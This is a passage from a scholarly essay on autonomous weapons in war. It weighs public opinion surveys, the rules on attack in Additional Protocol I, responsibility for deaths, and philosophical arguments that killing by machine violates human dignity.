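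The change between the equal-risk group and the next one is harder to explain away. Most people who prefer a human pilot when the risks are equal seem to give up that preference when it would mean more civilian deaths. Either their objection is contingent, or it is intrinsic but they think it matters less than preventing a few extra deaths.

About a third of respondents kept choosing the human even after reading that he was much more likely to hit civilians. The larger accuracy gap changed few more people's choices than the smaller one did. This would fit a principled objection among the remaining third, although people who disbelieved the figures would have answered the same way. The 2020 Ipsos poll gives a similar figure. About 61 per cent of people opposed the weapons and 66 per cent of those cited a moral line, which is roughly 40 per cent of everyone polled. The two samples differ too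 much for the match to prove anything, but both suggest that a large minority, rather than a majority, has a moral objection.

Promising that officers would answer for mistakes made no significant difference. In a survey of another 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

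The findings on dignity are mixed. A month after the main experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the same people again and scored their concern for human dignity. People with higher scores were more likely to prefer the piloted drone, but the researchers detected no such link in the groups where the piloted drone was riskier. One of the three questions behind the score was whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. That is close to a direct question about autonomous weapons, so some link was almost guaranteed.

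In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of dignity, but 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Some respondents in the control group wrote that killing should be done "by human hands", or that computers have no compassion, and none used the word dignity. The public may share the philosophers' discomfort but explain it differently.

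The Nigerian scenario could have made Americans unusually tolerant because the targets were terrorists. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, so the earlier finding is not limited to Americans, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

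The most recent large survey shows that the general dislike persists. In January 2026 Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to lethal force without human involvement. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who rejected machine killing on principle were less likely to support that use, but this objection had little bearing on their view of military AI in general. The strongest predictor of support across the six uses was whether someone thought AI beneficial. The survey compared types of use and did not specify that the machine was as accurate as a human.

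These results can be compared with attitudes to weapons that states have already banned. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 survey that asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most. But with deaths and effectiveness held constant, people still disliked nuclear weapons most, followed by biological and chemical ones. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they favoured even when a strike with one they disliked would have killed fewer people.

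The study suggests that public aversion to a type of weapon can persist even when people are given favourable facts about its results. However, it did not include autonomous weapons, and earlier experiments had found that many Americans would accept a nuclear strike if it worked better than the alternative. With autonomous drones, a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to win over most respondents.

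### What public opinion could prove about the law

If the Martens Clause only points back to custom, polls prove almost nothing, because custom comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires, not from what individuals say in online surveys. The Court was cautious even about governments' votes. Since 1961 the General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, often by large majorities. The judges saw these resolutions as a sign of deep concern, but not as proof of a legal ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

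On Cassese's approach, public opinion could help a court choose between two meanings of an unclear rule. A judge deciding how well a gun must recognise surrender might reasonably note that people in several countries care a great deal about whether machines hit the wrong person. That would support a high standard of accuracy, which the original depot gun can meet.

Public opinion matters most if conscience is an independent source of law, but the experiments create a problem for people who treat it as one. The word "dictates" suggests a settled conviction about right and wrong, not a preference that reverses when people read a new statistic. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that poll results depend on how the question is worded and may not reflect moral thought. Even if a majority held a firm conviction, that would show what people believe, not whether they are right. Philosophers such as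 Sparrow who draw on public revulsion face the same difficulty.

The polls are more useful as evidence to campaigners than to a court, because governments may ban a weapon their citizens dislike without proving that it is wrong in itself. Rosendorf and his co-authors doubt that support for such a ban would last if machines became more accurate than people, and they advise campaigners to combine moral arguments with warnings about accidents. If public conscience did make law directly, it could also be used to argue against human sentries. Most respondents who read that the human pilot was more likely to hit civilians wanted the commander to send the machine.

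## Whether the law of attack requires a human to decide

States wrote the Martens Clause for cases that no specific rule covers, but Additional Protocol I has detailed rules on attacks. Some lawyers think these rules already reserve certain judgements for people. If so, a weapon that made those judgements would be illegal today, and states would not need a new ban. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, made a similar argument against the campaigners in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), writing that if the weapons could not meet the legal standards, they would already be unlawful in themselves. Campaigners preferred not to rely on that argument. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014), Bonnie Docherty called the weapons' inability to comply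 with existing law a major problem, and new law the best solution.

### The rules on attack

Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and attack only military objectives. The law sets no numerical threshold for how much doubt protects a person from attack, so whoever programs an autonomous weapon has to choose one.

Under ICRC guidance from 2009, civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and so lose their protection, if their act is likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, causes the harm directly, and is designed to help the other side. A farmer would meet these conditions by carrying shells to a gun crew at the front, but not by selling the crew bread.

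The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker could expect, so an attack may be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen.

Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. Armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack.

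These words plainly address people. But the officer who switches on the depot gun has planned and decided on its use, so the words don't settle whether someone must also decide to shoot the particular man at the fence. That depends partly on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". If every burst from the gun is a separate attack, someone has to decide on each one, but if a night's guard duty is one attack, the officer's decision at dusk is enough. Lawyers ordinarily treat a bombardment of many shells as one attack, which favours counting the night as one. But it would be absurd to call three months of hunting across a province a single attack.

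Article 57 also requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must notice this. Either the weapon has to make the check, or a person has to stay awake and in contact with the weapon to make it.

### A proportionality judgement with numbers

Suppose an officer's troops are holding a bridge against six tanks. At 06:00 she sends out an autonomous drone to search the valley for tanks until noon. She judges that destroying one tank would justify at most three expected civilian deaths, and programs three as the drone's limit. The drone finds a tank beside a farmhouse with four people inside, and calculates that each has a 50 per cent chance of dying in the strike. The expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the drone may attack. As the morning goes on, the fixed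 limit and the officer's own judgement could come apart:

| Time | Situation | Expected deaths | Drone's fixed limit of three | Officer's likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | The tank is shelling the bridge; four people are in the house | 2 | Attack | Attack |
| 09:00 | The tank is about to cut off 200 retreating soldiers; eight people are in the house | 4 | Hold fire | Perhaps attack |
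| 11:00 | The enemy has agreed to leave the valley and the tank is driving away; four people are in the house | 2 | Attack | Hold fire |

Estimating civilian deaths requires relatively little discretion. Armies already base these estimates on a weapon's precision and blast, the strength of nearby buildings, and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt explains that the estimate only determines how senior the officer approving the attack must be, and that officer then judges whether the harm would be excessive.

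The officer used her discretion when she chose three. Another reasonable commander might have chosen one or five, because no common unit measures both the military value of a tank and the lives of a family. She would use her discretion again whenever the tank's military value changed. The drone attacks at 11:00 because it is still applying a judgement she made five hours earlier about a different situation.

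Schmitt anticipated this problem and proposed a very conservative starting limit that operators could adjust as the battle changed. The weapon could also adjust the limit by rule, for example by allowing more harm when it found a concentration of tanks and less when a tank was driving away from the front. If the limit fell to one for departing tanks, the drone would not fire at 11:00. It would also not fire at a tank that was only moving to a better firing position. A camera could not show that the enemy had agreed to withdraw, so someone would have to send the drone that information.

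The mismatch therefore grows the longer a weapon is out of contact. A human pilot with a broken radio wouldn't know about the withdrawal either, and Heller notes that a cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes while civilians arrive at its target.

An army can also avoid most of the weighing by setting the limit close to zero. The drone would then attack only when the expected harm to civilians was almost zero, though it would spare many tanks as a result. It would still have to estimate the harm, but it would not have to decide how much harm a tank was worth.

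### Asaro's argument that the law presupposes human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks that better estimates and limits do not address the main problem. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that the laws of war presuppose human fighters and require them to deliberate, rather than to produce a certain answer. On his account, when a commander weighs civilian lives against a military objective, the moral judgement partly determines how much weight each should have, so the commander cannot look up fixed values.

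Asaro also argues that the authority to kill cannot be delegated to a machine. A general can delegate it to a private because the private is also a responsible person, whom the general must still supervise, but a machine is not responsible for anything. Asaro also compares killing with a trial. In his view, due process is a right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to human understanding. He concludes that a machine could not acceptably replace a judge, however well it performed.

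Asaro's argument is intrinsic because he would require a person to make an informed decision about every use of lethal force, even if software became better than people at telling civilians from soldiers. In that case, he would want soldiers to use the software as an adviser. He would also reject having a person merely approve a list of targets without enough time or information, since such a person "may be no better than an automaton".

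The argument is weak as an account of existing law. The drafters of 1977 assumed that soldiers would be human, but that assumption did not prohibit machines from taking their place. Old traffic laws also assumed human drivers, and that alone did not make driverless cars illegal. The comparison with a trial is also strained, because the laws of war let a soldier shoot a sleeping enemy who has had no hearing and has done nothing specific to deserve it. Asaro calls human review a moral requirement, and a legal one only "in many important instances", and he wants a treaty to establish it. His argument works better as a reason for that treaty.

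### Binding discretion in advance

Two Israeli legal scholars, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, tried to explain why due process should matter in war at all. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful under principles borrowed from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Lieblich presented the argument to governments in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016). It has four steps:

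1. Most modern wars set a powerful state against an armed group in a weak or failing one. The state is then exercising power over individuals, much as a government agency does.
2. An official with discretion must consider each case and may not bind that discretion beforehand.
3. The duty of "constant care" in Article 57 should therefore include a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.
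4. An autonomous weapon follows rules that people fixed earlier, so a state that uses one has bound its discretion.

The rule in the second step is less strict than it sounds. Lieblich cites a British case, reported in 1971, about a company that had bought a very large number of gas cylinders for about £20 each. The government refused the company a grant because government policy excluded items costing under £25. The judges upheld the refusal, saying that officials may follow a firm policy as long as they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, the officer at the bridge could lawfully set a limit of three if news of the enemy's withdrawal could still stop the drone.

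Lieblich responds to several objections. He says any discretion the programmers exercised came at the wrong time. He distinguishes autonomous weapons from bullets and shells because circumstances rarely change in the moments before those land. He accepts that landmines also bind discretion, and thinks this may be part of what is wrong with them.

He replies that a commander's discretion does not govern the attack if she cannot predict what the weapon will do, and that a weapon she can predict exactly must be too simple to satisfy the laws of war. The second claim doesn't hold for simple tasks. Schmitt points out that where no civilians are nearby, forces may lawfully use even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. His examples are attacking tanks in a remote desert and launching the weapon from warships far from shipping routes. Lieblich replies that such places are rare, and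 that attackers may also owe some discretion to enemy soldiers, for instance to judge whether a man is out of the fight. He admits that this wider duty is less settled.

Later events have also weakened the description of war as administration. Lieblich expected states to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, but Ukraine tested its autonomous drones against another state's army. A Russian regiment is hard to see as subject to Ukrainian administration. The argument applies much better to an occupying army or a long campaign of drone strikes against suspected militants.

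Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty of discretion. The first, that rules fixed in advance produce bad decisions in a complex war, is a contingent objection. The second, that respect for a person requires considering that person's own case, sounds intrinsic. But he applies the ban only "as long as" machines lack true discretion, by which he means the ability to reflect on their own reasoning. He was describing rigid, pre-programmed systems. Current AI models can weigh facts that nobody listed in advance, though it is disputable whether they have the discretion he means, and a cheap attack drone may not carry a model that capable. The second objection is still contingent, because it would lapse if the software improved enough, even if that improvement is far off.

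At the same Geneva meeting, *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, objected that bans based on today's technology "make little sense" because the technology might improve. This objection is too hasty, since states can amend a treaty when the reasons for it no longer hold.

A recent law review article, *Programmed to Obey* (2025), offers a version of the argument against autonomous weapons that would hold even if they followed the rules better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so people can do better than the law demands. This is true, and it matters morally. But commanders may lawfully order their troops to fire on every lawful target they see, and a soldier who declines may face punishment. The law allows restraint but does not require anyone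 to consider it before each shot.

### What planners can decide beforehand

Schmitt and Heller both say that the human decision is made earlier, by the people who program the weapon and send it out. The planner may choose a class of targets, as the crews who laid CAPTOR mines did, and is responsible for that choice. If she sends a weapon into a town where it will probably cause excessive harm, she has broken the rule on proportionality, whoever or whatever picks the individual targets.

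On this view, the law mainly governs results, and might even require autonomy. Article 57 requires an attacker to choose the available weapon that endangers civilians least, if it would be as effective militarily. Schmitt infers that an army may not use an autonomous weapon where a human-controlled one would cause less harm without military disadvantage or serious risk to its operator. Heller infers, conversely, that a future state would have to use an autonomous weapon if it had one that endangered civilians less.

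Heller also thinks planners decide better than people in battle. He wants humans to certify a weapon before combat instead of supervising each attack, because supervisors under pressure either trust the machine too much or ignore it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Heller accepts that humans have some advantages over machines. He thinks a soldier would be better able to recognise that children with realistic toy guns were playing, but he doubts that a frightened soldier who had not slept for 36 hours would manage it.

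The *Vincennes* incident is strong evidence against assuming that a human supervisor makes an attack safer. But it does not solve the problem at the bridge, because a calm officer at 06:00 doesn't know about the withdrawal, even though she may reason better than a frightened one at 11:00.

The law also regulates the care an attacker takes, as well as the results. An artillery crew that shells a house without checking who is inside breaks Article 57 even if everyone in it turns out to be an enemy soldier. But soldiers already use radar and cameras to take that care, and the article does not require a person to make the final check if a machine can make it equally well. It does require a human check where one is feasible and would improve the result, though that duty would shrink as machines improved.

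Existing law therefore requires that attacks be planned by people and that there be some working means of stopping them. It probably does not require a person to approve every target, so imposing that requirement would take a new treaty.

These duties affect some targeting functions much more than others. They give no reason to stop a machine from detecting a tank, tracking it or steering a missile towards it, and Asaro also accepts automation of those steps. Judging civilian harm is harder to hand over because someone has to decide how much weight to give the harm. Stopping an attack is also harder to hand over because the reason to stop may appear only after the planner has finished deciding. How hard it is to hand over identification depends on the target, since a planner can describe a tank in advance far more easily than every way a farmer might join the fighting.

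### Responsibility for each death

Another argument for human decisions concerns who can be held responsible for a killing. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the designers if they had warned the army of the risk, or if the system had since learned from experience. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice the commander did not control. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to bear full responsibility.

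Sparrow argues that someone must be justly responsible for each death in war. If nobody is, he writes, we treat enemies "like vermin", and their families cannot learn who killed them and why. He makes an exception for accidents and condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

This objection grows stronger as machines become more independent, and disappears only if they become persons who can answer for themselves. Better accuracy alone would not remove it. But it depends on the machine doing things that its users neither intended nor could predict. If a weapon killed only the people its commander meant it to kill, he could answer for all of those deaths. Sparrow also accepts that existing weapons with limited autonomy raise no new ethical problem of this kind. This seems to include the depot gun, which applies a target profile that an officer chose.

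Criminal law already covers deliberate misuse. Schmitt notes that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, as is an operator who uses a weapon in a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, their superiors are also liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't make an officer liable for a weapon as if it were a subordinate, because a weapon cannot commit a crime.

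Honest mistakes are a harder case. The sentry and the gun at the depot each shot two harmless people in a year. Heller argues that the gap in criminal responsibility is the same in both cases, because a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian for an attacker has not committed a war crime either. Heller is right about international criminal law, but an army can often punish a careless sentry under its own military code. With the gun, investigators would have to find carelessness in the testing, the programming or the officer's settings, and many people might share the blame.

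Heller thinks large teams can make it easier to find someone responsible. In his example, a weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers. The officer who launched it didn't know about this fault, but the programmer did, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is doubtful, because a person can normally be convicted of aiding a crime only if someone else committed one, and the officer did not. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the unwitting officer.

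States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the general rules in 2001, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies them to weapons that use AI. Additional Protocol I requires a state to pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations by its forces. But Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warned that the usual ways of assigning responsibility depend on control or foreseeability, and that autonomy reduces both. If the army tested the depot gun properly and took every feasible precaution, the two deaths may not be violations. States could agree to pay for such deaths however careful they had been, just as owners of dangerous animals in many countries must pay for the injuries their animals cause.

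Sparrow wants a person to answer to the family, so compensation would not satisfy him. The officer at the depot can explain why he guarded that fence during those hours with a gun set to that profile. He may not be able to explain why the gun classified a lost driver as a saboteur. A human sentry's commander might be equally unable to explain the sentry's mistake, but the family could at least ask the sentry.

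## Whether killing by machine denies human dignity

A family might learn that the depot gun made no more mistakes than the sentry had, accept the army's compensation, and still feel that a machine should not have killed their relative. People who share that feeling often say that such a killing violates human dignity. Of all the objections to autonomous weapons, this one has the best claim to be intrinsic, because its defenders say it would hold even if machines performed better than soldiers.

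### Heyns on the gravity of killing

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator, made the best-known version of the dignity objection in 2016. He wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. He concluded that a human must decide afresh each time, because otherwise the target is reduced from a human being to "an object eligible for mechanized targeting," in a phrase that Heller quotes.

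Heyns claimed both that a killer must understand what it means to take a life and that nobody should treat the victim as a thing. These claims are separate, because a sniper may fully understand what killing means and still think of his targets as vermin.

He had been less absolute in a 2013 report to the UN, where he allowed that if robots could follow the laws of war better than people, states might even be obliged to use them. He may have thought that dignity and the duty to save lives could conflict, which would make the objection intrinsic but not decisive.

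*Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) states the argument in its simplest form. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, it kills him disrespectfully. Killing someone disrespectfully is wrong. So it is wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill anyone. The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes what critics of autonomous weapons need to prove. They have to identify something that makes killing by a human respectful, or at least not disrespectful, and that is missing when a machine does it.

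### Nagel's constraint

Sparrow found a candidate in "War and Massacre", an essay that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why soldiers may not massacre civilians even when a massacre would save more lives than it took. He thought adding up deaths could not explain this rule, so it had to come from limits on what one person may do to another.

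Nagel proposed that hostile treatment has to be addressed to its target as a person. It should express an attitude "to him rather than just to the situation", so that he can see that the attack is meant for him. A soldier who shoots at an enemy machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If the soldier killed the gunner's children to break their father's nerve, he would be using them as a means, and nothing about the children themselves would explain the attack.

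Nagel applied the same idea to weapons. A soldier may stop an enemy who threatens him, but an expanding bullet such as the dumdum does more damage than is needed to stop the enemy. Nagel thought such a weapon attacks the human being as well as the combatant, and he condemned flamethrowers and napalm for the same reason. His constraint gives an intrinsic reason for the ban on expanding bullets, which the diplomats of 1899 had defended on the ground that the bullets caused useless suffering.

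The constraint permits violent deaths. A soldier may kill a frightened conscript with a shell, provided that the soldier targets him as a combatant.

### Sparrow's argument step by step

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, grants more to the other side than most critics do. He accepts that in restricted settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, machines might identify targets more reliably than people. He then tries to explain why many people would still object. His first argument runs as follows:

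1. Even in war, whatever someone intentionally does to another person must be aimed at that person as a subject. This is Nagel's constraint.
2. Killing an enemy can satisfy the constraint if the killer acknowledges what makes him a lawful target, and so acknowledges that he might have had a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, "there is no one who decides" whether its target should live or die.
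4. Nobody therefore stands in the required relation to the person killed, and the killing fails to respect his humanity.

Sparrow himself doubts the third step, because it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and she can supply the relation. She may not know whom she is killing, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow adds that people are also uneasy about long-range killing and landmines, so the comparison might make them think worse of those weapons instead of better of robots.

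Sparrow's remaining reservation is that the more a manufacturer praises a weapon's ability to make complex choices, the harder it is to see the weapon as merely carrying out an officer's intentions. His definition of an autonomous weapon reflects this worry, since it covers only machines complex enough that some uncertainty remains about which targets they will attack and why, even when they work perfectly. The officer at the depot doesn't know whom the gun will shoot, but she generally knows why it will shoot, so the gun may fall outside his definition.

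Because the officer can supply the missing relation, Sparrow needs a further argument, which concerns what her choice of weapon expresses:

1. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared social understandings.
2. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill a human being expresses deep disrespect for the value of that life, as if the enemy were vermin.
3. An officer who sends one therefore disrespects the people it kills, even if she is the killer and they are lawful targets.

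He compares this with mutilating a corpse. Mutilation is wrong because of what it expresses about the dead man, since he feels nothing and so cannot be caused unnecessary suffering. Societies differ over which treatment counts as mutilation.

Sparrow also answers the objection that a missile causes the same death whether a robot or a pilot fires it. He argues that if the robot is the officer's tool, her weapon is the whole system, including the software that finds the target. Two weapons can therefore differ morally even if they fire identical missiles. On this view, the matching bullet wounds at the depot don't settle the moral question. The argument doesn't affect the legal test of superfluous injury, which depends only on the harm.

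### Whether the machine decides anything

Baker, the military ethicist, thinks the word "decide" misleads critics. In his view a weapon decides nothing, so it makes no sense to say that anyone has delegated or ceded a decision to it. Heller agrees, and gives an example of a targeting rule in simplified code. The weapon fires if its camera image matches a stored image with more than 95 per cent probability, and otherwise keeps searching. On this view, the people who wrote and activated that rule decided to kill whoever fits it.

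Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had argued against this view in 2015. They wrote that an autonomous weapon is surely not "totally inert", because its purpose is to discriminate between targets and do the work a soldier would have done. They have a point about sophisticated systems, since developers train modern image-recognition software on examples and nobody writes down the rule by which it distinguishes a rifle from a broom. But a wine-grading machine also sorts things by a rule that nobody wrote, and few people would say it makes a judgement of taste.

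The dignity objection doesn't depend on machines making decisions. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller that the important change is in the human role. Machines now fill a role in warfare that people had assumed required human judgement, and this deserves scrutiny whether or not one calls a machine's output a decision. All three agree that machines don't decide as people do. Heller infers that a human must have made the decision, whereas Schwarz and Renic infer that a human ought to make it.

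Baker's reply therefore defeats the claim that an officer hands her decision to a machine, but not Sparrow's third step, that no one decided about this particular person. Whether this matters depends on whether it is enough to decide to kill everyone who fits a certain description.

Jenkins and Purves think it is acceptable to kill people without knowing who they are, or at least that armies have long acted as though it were. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), their response to Sparrow, they call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". Heller gives examples of accepted weapons. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the people below. A Brimstone missile can search for a tank by its radar signature. Artillery crews fire back at guns located by radar and kill whoever is standing near those guns.

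Schwarz and Renic answer that the gunners in such cases still understand what a human target is and what it means to kill one. They also distinguish CAPTOR, the Cold War anti-submarine mine, from the systems that most worry critics, which will use AI to identify targets on much broader criteria. They may be right about those future systems, but their distinction puts the depot gun in the same category as CAPTOR, and the officers who set up each weapon understood that people would die.

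### A named fighter and a man who fits a profile

Two hypothetical attacks help show what the missing decision would add. In the first, an officer has studied a militia commander for weeks and knows his name, his face and the ambushes he has planned. She watches on video as he walks into an empty farmhouse, then fires a missile. In the second, her troops are defending a riverbank. She sends a drone along the far bank for an hour to kill anyone in enemy uniform carrying an anti-tank launcher. The drone finds one such man and kills him, and she never learns who he was. Both men are lawful targets, both die instantly, and neither strike harms anyone else.

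By Nagel's standard, the attack on the man with the launcher is in one way better than the attack on the commander. The officer had the man killed for what he was doing at that moment, which threatened her troops, and he could have recognised himself as the object of that attack. The commander may not have been threatening anyone when he was attacked. Many people would feel that the officer treated the commander more like a person, since she at least knew who he was, but she could have known his name and still held him in complete contempt. The laws of war have also restricted some ways of singling people out. Lieber's code of 1863 forbade armies to declare an individual enemy an outlaw whom any captor could kill without trial.

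The two attacks differ in how the officer picked out the target and in whether a person or a machine took the last step. Varying these separately gives four cases:

| How the officer chose the target | A person confirms the target and fires | A machine finds the target and fires |
|---|---|---|
| As an individual | Missile fired at a named fighter | Drone that hunts for one man's face |
| By description | Drone crew who shoot men fitting a pattern | Drone sent to kill anyone matching a profile |

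In signature strikes, American drone crews have often targeted groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who the men were. Heller says these strikes account for the vast majority of drone killings. If dignity requires the killer to have chosen the victim as an individual, the strikes violated it even though people watched the screen and fired. An autonomous drone that searches for one particular man's face would be acceptable on that view.

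Heyns would draw the line elsewhere. He would presumably accept a crew that considered each strike properly and reject the face-hunting drone, because with the drone nobody makes a new decision at the moment of killing. But the crew and the profile drone may apply exactly the same description of a target. The difference is that someone in the crew looks at this man, knows that he is about to die, and could refuse to fire. If machine killing is wrong in itself for Heyns's reason, it must be wrong because no such person is involved at that moment.

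### What a soldier contributes to a killing

Lim considers the suggestion that a respectful killer must be able to feel what killing means. Lim points out that this ability is not enough, because the soldier would also have to use it. Soldiers in a firefight hardly have time to reflect on the value of an enemy's life, and one who fires to survive may see his enemy as little more than an obstacle. If respect requires reflection before each shot, most killing by humans is disrespectful too.

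Lim adds that emotion can make soldiers see threats that aren't there. In July 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun. Lim quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who says that the crew killed eleven unarmed people and that feelings about danger may have shaped what the gunner saw. This is a good reason not to romanticise human judgement, but it concerns errors. Someone could agree that strong feelings often lead to mistakes and still think a killer owes the victim understanding.

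A defender of the dignity argument could say that a soldier's capacity to understand violent death matters in itself. Schwarz and Renic say that critics of autonomous weapons don't have to assume that soldiers are good. These critics care that a soldier has some grasp of vulnerability and violent death, while a machine has none. This capacity might matter even when the soldier doesn't use it. People would object to a judge who sentenced defendants by tossing a coin, even if a tired judge had thought no harder, because they could ask the tired judge for his reasons and reproach him for his laziness. But on this reasoning the soldier's capacity is valuable because it makes him answerable, and the officer who set up the depot gun has the same capacity and can answer for setting it up.

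Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, proposes instead that the problem is that something without consciousness does violence to a conscious being. This view has the advantage of not depending on what soldiers feel. But a shell isn't conscious either, so the view distinguishes autonomous weapons from shells only if the violence begins with the machine rather than the person who sent it.

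Some critics think killing should be hard on the killer. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argued in 2019 that society loses a basic humanitarian norm if no soldier bears the mental burden of having killed. The philosopher Linda Eggert has similarly argued that machines, unlike soldiers, do not struggle to do the right thing and so should not get the same legal leeway.

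Heller replies that many soldiers carry no such burden. One drone pilot described his work as "like a video game". Studies have found much lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, and one study found even fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots of crewed aircraft. Heller also notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may feel heavily burdened by the deaths it causes. That is possible, although someone who never sees the dead will probably feel less burdened.

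It is also unclear why the killer's distress should matter to the person killed. If two soldiers each lawfully shoot an enemy, and only one has nightmares afterwards, it would be strange to say that the other's victim suffered an additional wrong. The distress makes more sense as a burden on society. A country whose soldiers come home troubled is reminded of what its wars involve and may start fewer of them. This argument is serious, but it depends on a prediction about how countries behave.

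#### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave a more careful account of what the machine lacks. They asked readers to imagine a racist who wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins a just war because it gives him the chance. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people feel something is wrong with sending this man to fight, even though a decent soldier would have killed the same people. The philosophers concluded that it matters whether a killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting others from an unjust attack.

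Consider a racist soldier who follows the rules perfectly but kills out of hatred. A machine doesn't act from hatred, but it doesn't act for the right reasons either, because it has no reasons of its own. It is more like a soldier who feels nothing about killing and follows the rules out of habit. The argument is that if it would be wrong to send that soldier, it would also be wrong to send the machine. This objection would apply even if machines followed the rules as well as humans do, since the objection to the racist soldier holds despite his perfect record.

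The example of the racist supports the argument less than it seems to. He disturbs us because of his character, and we might also fear what he would do if nobody were watching. Neither concern applies to a machine. The officer at the depot may also have excellent reasons for guarding the ammunition, and if the gun is her tool, her reasons are the ones that count, just as we don't ask whether a bullet acts for the right reasons. The argument therefore works only if the machine is enough of an agent for its lack of reasons to matter, which is why it includes the claim that the machine is not inert.

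They did not think the objection was decisive. They wrote that if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, that might well outweigh the absence of the right reasons. An intrinsic objection can therefore be outweighed if enough lives are saved.

In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that a soldier's freedom to hold back is part of human agency, and that agency is part of dignity. They fear that autonomous weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized."

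An army could address that fear by setting its weapons to be much more restrained than the law requires. That would not restore the soldier's choice, which Shany and Shereshevsky value. But if that choice is what matters, the dignity at stake seems to belong at least partly to the soldier. Few people would say that the army degraded the sentry by relieving him and switching on the gun, and the man at the fence had no right to the restraint the sentry might have shown.

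### What dignity means

Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, observes that most writing on the subject uses dignity to argue for a prohibition, and that this argument faces several major obstacles. The first is the concept of dignity itself, because two writers can agree that machine killing violates dignity but mean different things by the word.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to a person's experience of humiliation. On that definition, he argues, a machine's inability to understand the value of life makes no difference, because people attacked by a bomber are in the same position whether or not a human is flying it. He also notes that every feature that makes autonomous weapons look undignified can be present in conventional warfare.

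Birnbacher's definition is too narrow. Lim, who otherwise rejects the dignity argument, gives the example of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. The producers are humiliating him even though he doesn't feel humiliated. The law against mutilating the dead also supports a broader definition, since a corpse feels nothing.

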